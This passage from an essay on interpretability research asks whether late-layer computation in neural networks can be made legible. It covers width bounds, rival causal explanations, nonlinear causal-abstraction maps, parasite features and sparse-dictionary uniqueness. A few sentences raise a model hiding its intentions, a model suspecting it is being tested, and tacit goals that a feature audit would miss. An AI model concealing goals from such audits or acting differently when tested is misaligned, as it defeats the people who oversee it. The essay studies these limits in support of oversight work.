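- Computing features can take far more width than storing them (proved for certain families of tasks).
- Late layers compute features in the way these tasks require (assumed).
- To understand a computation, a person has to take in as much information as the network's parameters contain (assumed).
- So people cannot understand what late layers compute.

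The conditions of the proof make the second step doubtful. All inputs and outputs are yes/no values, and the construction gets exponentially wider as more inputs are active at once. The sharpest bound applies when the order of the outputs is part of the task, and the bounds for unordered outputs are weaker. Shi and colleagues also stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must handle a family of tasks, so a network specialized for one task can be much narrower. They describe a construction by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues that computes every possible pair in a fixed arrangement. Its width grows only as about the fourth root of the number of outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

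The third step fails because an explanation can be long without being hard to understand. The network needs its 18.5 million bits to specify which pairs of inputs to combine and where to put the results, and a written list of the pairs would contain the same information. Each line would be legible, for example "output 7 is on when inputs 3 and 12 are on", and a person who cares only about output 7 could read that line and skip the rest.

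The bound can also help a reader, because it limits the number of features to find. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters with 16 bits each contains about 268 million bits, enough to specify the order of at most about 12 million outputs. That is fewer than the 16 million latents in the dictionary for GPT-4. By the same calculation, the limit for all of Llama 3 8B is about 4 billion outputs, so a complete list could still be far too long to read.

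### Many explanations for one network

A third argument grants that researchers can find legible explanations, but denies that these explain what the network does:

- Different decompositions can fit the same activity or behavior equally well (proved in some settings and observed in others).
- No further evidence can single out the right one (assumed).
- A decomposition with equally good rivals does not explain what the network does (assumed).
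- So no method can provide a legible explanation of such a network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example of rival explanations. A circuit receives four yes/no inputs. On one account, it computes whether the first two inputs match ($B_1$) and whether the last two match ($B_2$), then outputs "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. On another account, it computes $B_1$ and, directly from all four inputs, the final answer $D$, which it copies to the output. $B_1$ and $B_2$ together determine $D$, and $B_1$ and $D$ together determine $B_2$, so both accounts describe the same states in different variables.

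The accounts differ on what happens when an experimenter flips $B_1$. The answer flips if $B_2$ is held fixed, but not if $D$ is held fixed. To choose between the accounts, the experimenter has to know which variables the circuit can change separately.

Restricting the search to linear maps sometimes helps. If a layer represents only $B_1$ and $B_2$, each along its own direction, no linear map can produce $D$, because $D$ depends on their combination. But if the layer also represents the combination, linear maps can recover the variables in both accounts. In the mouse code $(s, c, 0.5 \cdot sc)$, for example, a linear decoder can read the two fruits, or one fruit and "match". Nonlinear mixing can thus allow more explanations to fit, even when every variable is easy to read.

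Dictionaries for language models have a similar ambiguity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. The second SAE had only 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, but it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many latents that look like basic units may therefore be combinations of others. The team examined only the directions, so the result does not show which units GPT-2 uses. Dictionaries of the same size matched more closely. In two trained from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

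In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the team to check every candidate explanation. In every case they found several acceptable explanations. Different circuits reproduced the same behavior, and different algorithms passed the same causal tests.

### How flexible maps make any algorithm fit

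Those causal tests come from a framework called causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm with a named intermediate variable, then search for an invertible map $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates. One block of the coordinates is supposed to represent the variable. The researchers run the network on two inputs, which produce the activity vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, and combine them:

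$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{block from } \phi(h_2),\ \text{the rest from } \phi(h_1)\bigr)$$

The network then continues from $h'$. The score is how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would output if its variable had the value from the second input.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty when $\phi$ can be any invertible function. If a network solves a task, some map will match it perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof has four further assumptions:

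- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- For every output, each layer has some activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

These assumptions are plausible for language models, though the second and third can fail. Because each input produces a different activity vector, the map can work like an enormous lookup table, sending every mixture of two runs to an activity vector that produces the output the algorithm requires.

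Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Their scores followed the model's ability at the task more closely than those of the nonlinear maps did.

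In another of their experiments, a small three-layer network received four vectors and, like the circuit above, had to compare whether the first two matched with whether the last two did. When the researchers used linear maps to look for the two intermediate answers, the score dropped substantially in the third and final layer. With nonlinear maps, it stayed near its maximum in all three layers. The score alone does not show whether the third layer encodes the answers nonlinearly or the nonlinear map computes them itself.

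Philosophers have long faced a similar problem with physical systems. If every mapping from physical states to computational states counts, too many systems carry out any given computation. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to accept. Testing generalization did expose the weakness of the nonlinear maps for Pythia, which scored low on test sentences with names that were not in the training data.

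Even linear maps can produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. One extra neuron records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. Suppose the activity, written as (gender neuron, number direction), is (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman", and a positive second entry makes the model write "are". Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the "woman" run into the "man" run gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". This test wrongly indicates that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

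The team found such "parasite features" in trained language models on verb agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In the gender example, checking the two entries separately would reveal the mistake, because replacing "man" with "woman" in the input never changes the number direction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions also does not show where in a network each variable is.

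### Conditions that guarantee a single answer

The second step of the uniqueness argument fails if some conditions leave only one possible answer, and such conditions exist for sparse dictionaries. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that under their conditions, any sparse method that reconstructs the data recovers the original directions, apart from trivial changes such as their order. Roughly, different sparse combinations must produce different vectors, and the data must contain enough examples. The three colors stored in two dimensions violate the first requirement if all three can appear together. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) covers noisy data and remarks that deep learning models have few guarantees of this kind.

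An SAE's simple encoder needs stricter conditions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified SAE has a unique and correct solution when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. When more are active at once, even a perfectly trained SAE can get them wrong. In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The resulting activity is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. Task variables always have a value, so they are far from meeting the rarity condition.

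Klindt and colleagues look to how a network learns for a guarantee that the variables behind its data can be recovered. They cite a proof that a classifier with the lowest possible training loss represents these variables up to a linear map, and propose using sparse coding to separate them. The proof assumes that an invertible process generates the data from the variables and that the layer has as many dimensions as there are variables. Superposition violates the second assumption, so the proof and sparse coding together do not yet provide that guarantee.

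Dictionaries may still be stable in a weaker sense. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the latents that reappeared across training runs carried most of the information needed for predictions. The other latents changed between runs but were concentrated in subspaces that reappeared. Researchers could therefore agree on a subspace even if they disagreed about which of its directions to name.

Where several explanations remain, the problem is too many legible explanations rather than none. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose the dictionary size that suits their task. But two explanations that lead to the same predictions in every test so far may lead to different ones in a new situation, for example about whether a model will hide its intentions. Shi and colleagues note that even a random layer can make every pairwise combination of its inputs readable, so a decoder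 may find variables that the network never uses. Interventions can rule out many rival explanations, especially if researchers test the explanations on inputs and changes that they didn't use to fit the map.

### Concepts people do not have

The strong feature hypothesis claims that every variable a network computes with is a direction in its activity, and that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a large enough catalog of features would describe the whole network. But the first can be true without the second, because a direction can have a definite role in a computation and still mean nothing to a person who examines it in isolation.

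The argument that some features will never be legible goes as follows:

- Training favors variables that help a network do its task, whether or not people have words for them (true by design).
- Some of these variables have no short description in human terms (assumed).
- Late layers use such variables to choose their outputs (assumed).
- So some late computation will remain illegible however good the methods become.

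A variable in ordinary software can have a precise role and still be hard to describe. For example, a program that repeats a step many times may use a counter to track the repetitions, and the counter need not correspond to anything in the input or output. Someone who looked only at the inputs that made the counter high might see no pattern. Someone who labels a language model's latents using only the texts that activate them could miss a similar variable.

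Even familiar concepts may not be basic units. A network could have one feature for dogs, a separate feature for each breed, or a shared "dog" direction with small variations, and nothing about dogs determines which it should use.

A network may also compute something without representing it as a variable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program that explores thousands of continuations must represent the move it chooses, but the reason for choosing it may exist only in the search as a whole. Bacteria behave as if they had the goal of reproducing, though nothing inside them stands for that goal. If an AI system pursued a goal in this way, the goal would not appear in any catalog of its features, and someone who checked every entry could wrongly conclude that the system had no such goal.

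These cases are stronger evidence against catalogs of features than against legibility. A person can understand the counter by learning what the loop does. The chess program's choice also has a short explanation, which is that the program looked ahead and this move led to better positions. That explanation is legible even though it describes a procedure rather than a feature.

What counts as "human terms" also changes as people learn new concepts. Nobody could have described entropy briefly before physicists developed the concept, and students now learn it in introductory courses. But some concepts, perhaps including those that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, may remain illegible even to the people who use them, because none of those people can state a rule.

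How much illegible variables matter depends on what an explanation is for. An investigator who wants to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested may need only one variable, and it makes little difference how many others are illegible. The argument from missing concepts is a much more serious problem for certifying that a model has no dangerous goals, because the investigator would have to account for everything that could amount to such a goal, including tacit ones.

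No study covered here has identified a late-layer variable that clearly affects a model's decisions but that people cannot describe even after a serious attempt. A failed description is weak evidence that a variable cannot be described. For example, most of the descriptions of Gemma's latents that had failed at first passed after an AI agent revised them.

### What it would take to establish a limit

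To prove a limit on sparse dictionaries, researchers could show that, for a particular kind of code, every dictionary of a given size and sparsity loses activity that the output depends on. Cui and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified SAE and idealized features. Researchers would also have to show that late layers use that kind of code.

An experiment could compare early and late layers using dictionaries of many designs and sizes. Researchers would name a variable in advance and choose tasks that depend on it. While the model did those tasks, they would replace the layers' activity with the dictionaries' reconstructions. If this kept harming performance only in late layers, however large the dictionaries became, but a linear decoder could still read the variable there, the result would show a limit of dictionaries. It would not support premise (5), because the variable has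 a name and another method can find it.

A limit on all compact descriptions is much harder to prove. Someone would have to show that no description below a certain length predicts what a late layer does, to a stated accuracy and for a stated range of inputs. A counting argument proves this for most possible functions, but not for any particular network. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which no one can prove from those axioms that any specific object lacks a shorter description. A proof about a particular network would therefore probably have to restrict the descriptions it covers, for example to rules that a person could apply within an hour.

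Experiments could provide weaker evidence by measuring how accuracy improves as descriptions get longer. If people and AI systems found that descriptions of late layers became accurate only when they were nearly as long as the weights, a short, accurate description would seem unlikely to exist. Networks trained to memorize random labels would be a useful comparison, because nothing much shorter than the labels can describe what those networks have learned. But failing to find a short description would not prove that none exists. A cipher, for example, is a short program with a secret key, and someone who sees only its inputs and outputs may have no practical way to work out the key.

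A limit on human understanding depends on facts about people, so a theorem about networks cannot establish it alone. An experiment to test for such a limit would need a short description of the network, shown to be correct by a computer that uses it to predict the network's behavior. One group of people would study the description with plenty of time and good software, while a comparison group would practice predicting the behavior without it. If both groups predicted equally badly, the obstacle would be the readers' ability rather than the description. The experiment should test teams as well as individuals, since people already build machines that no single engineer fully understands.
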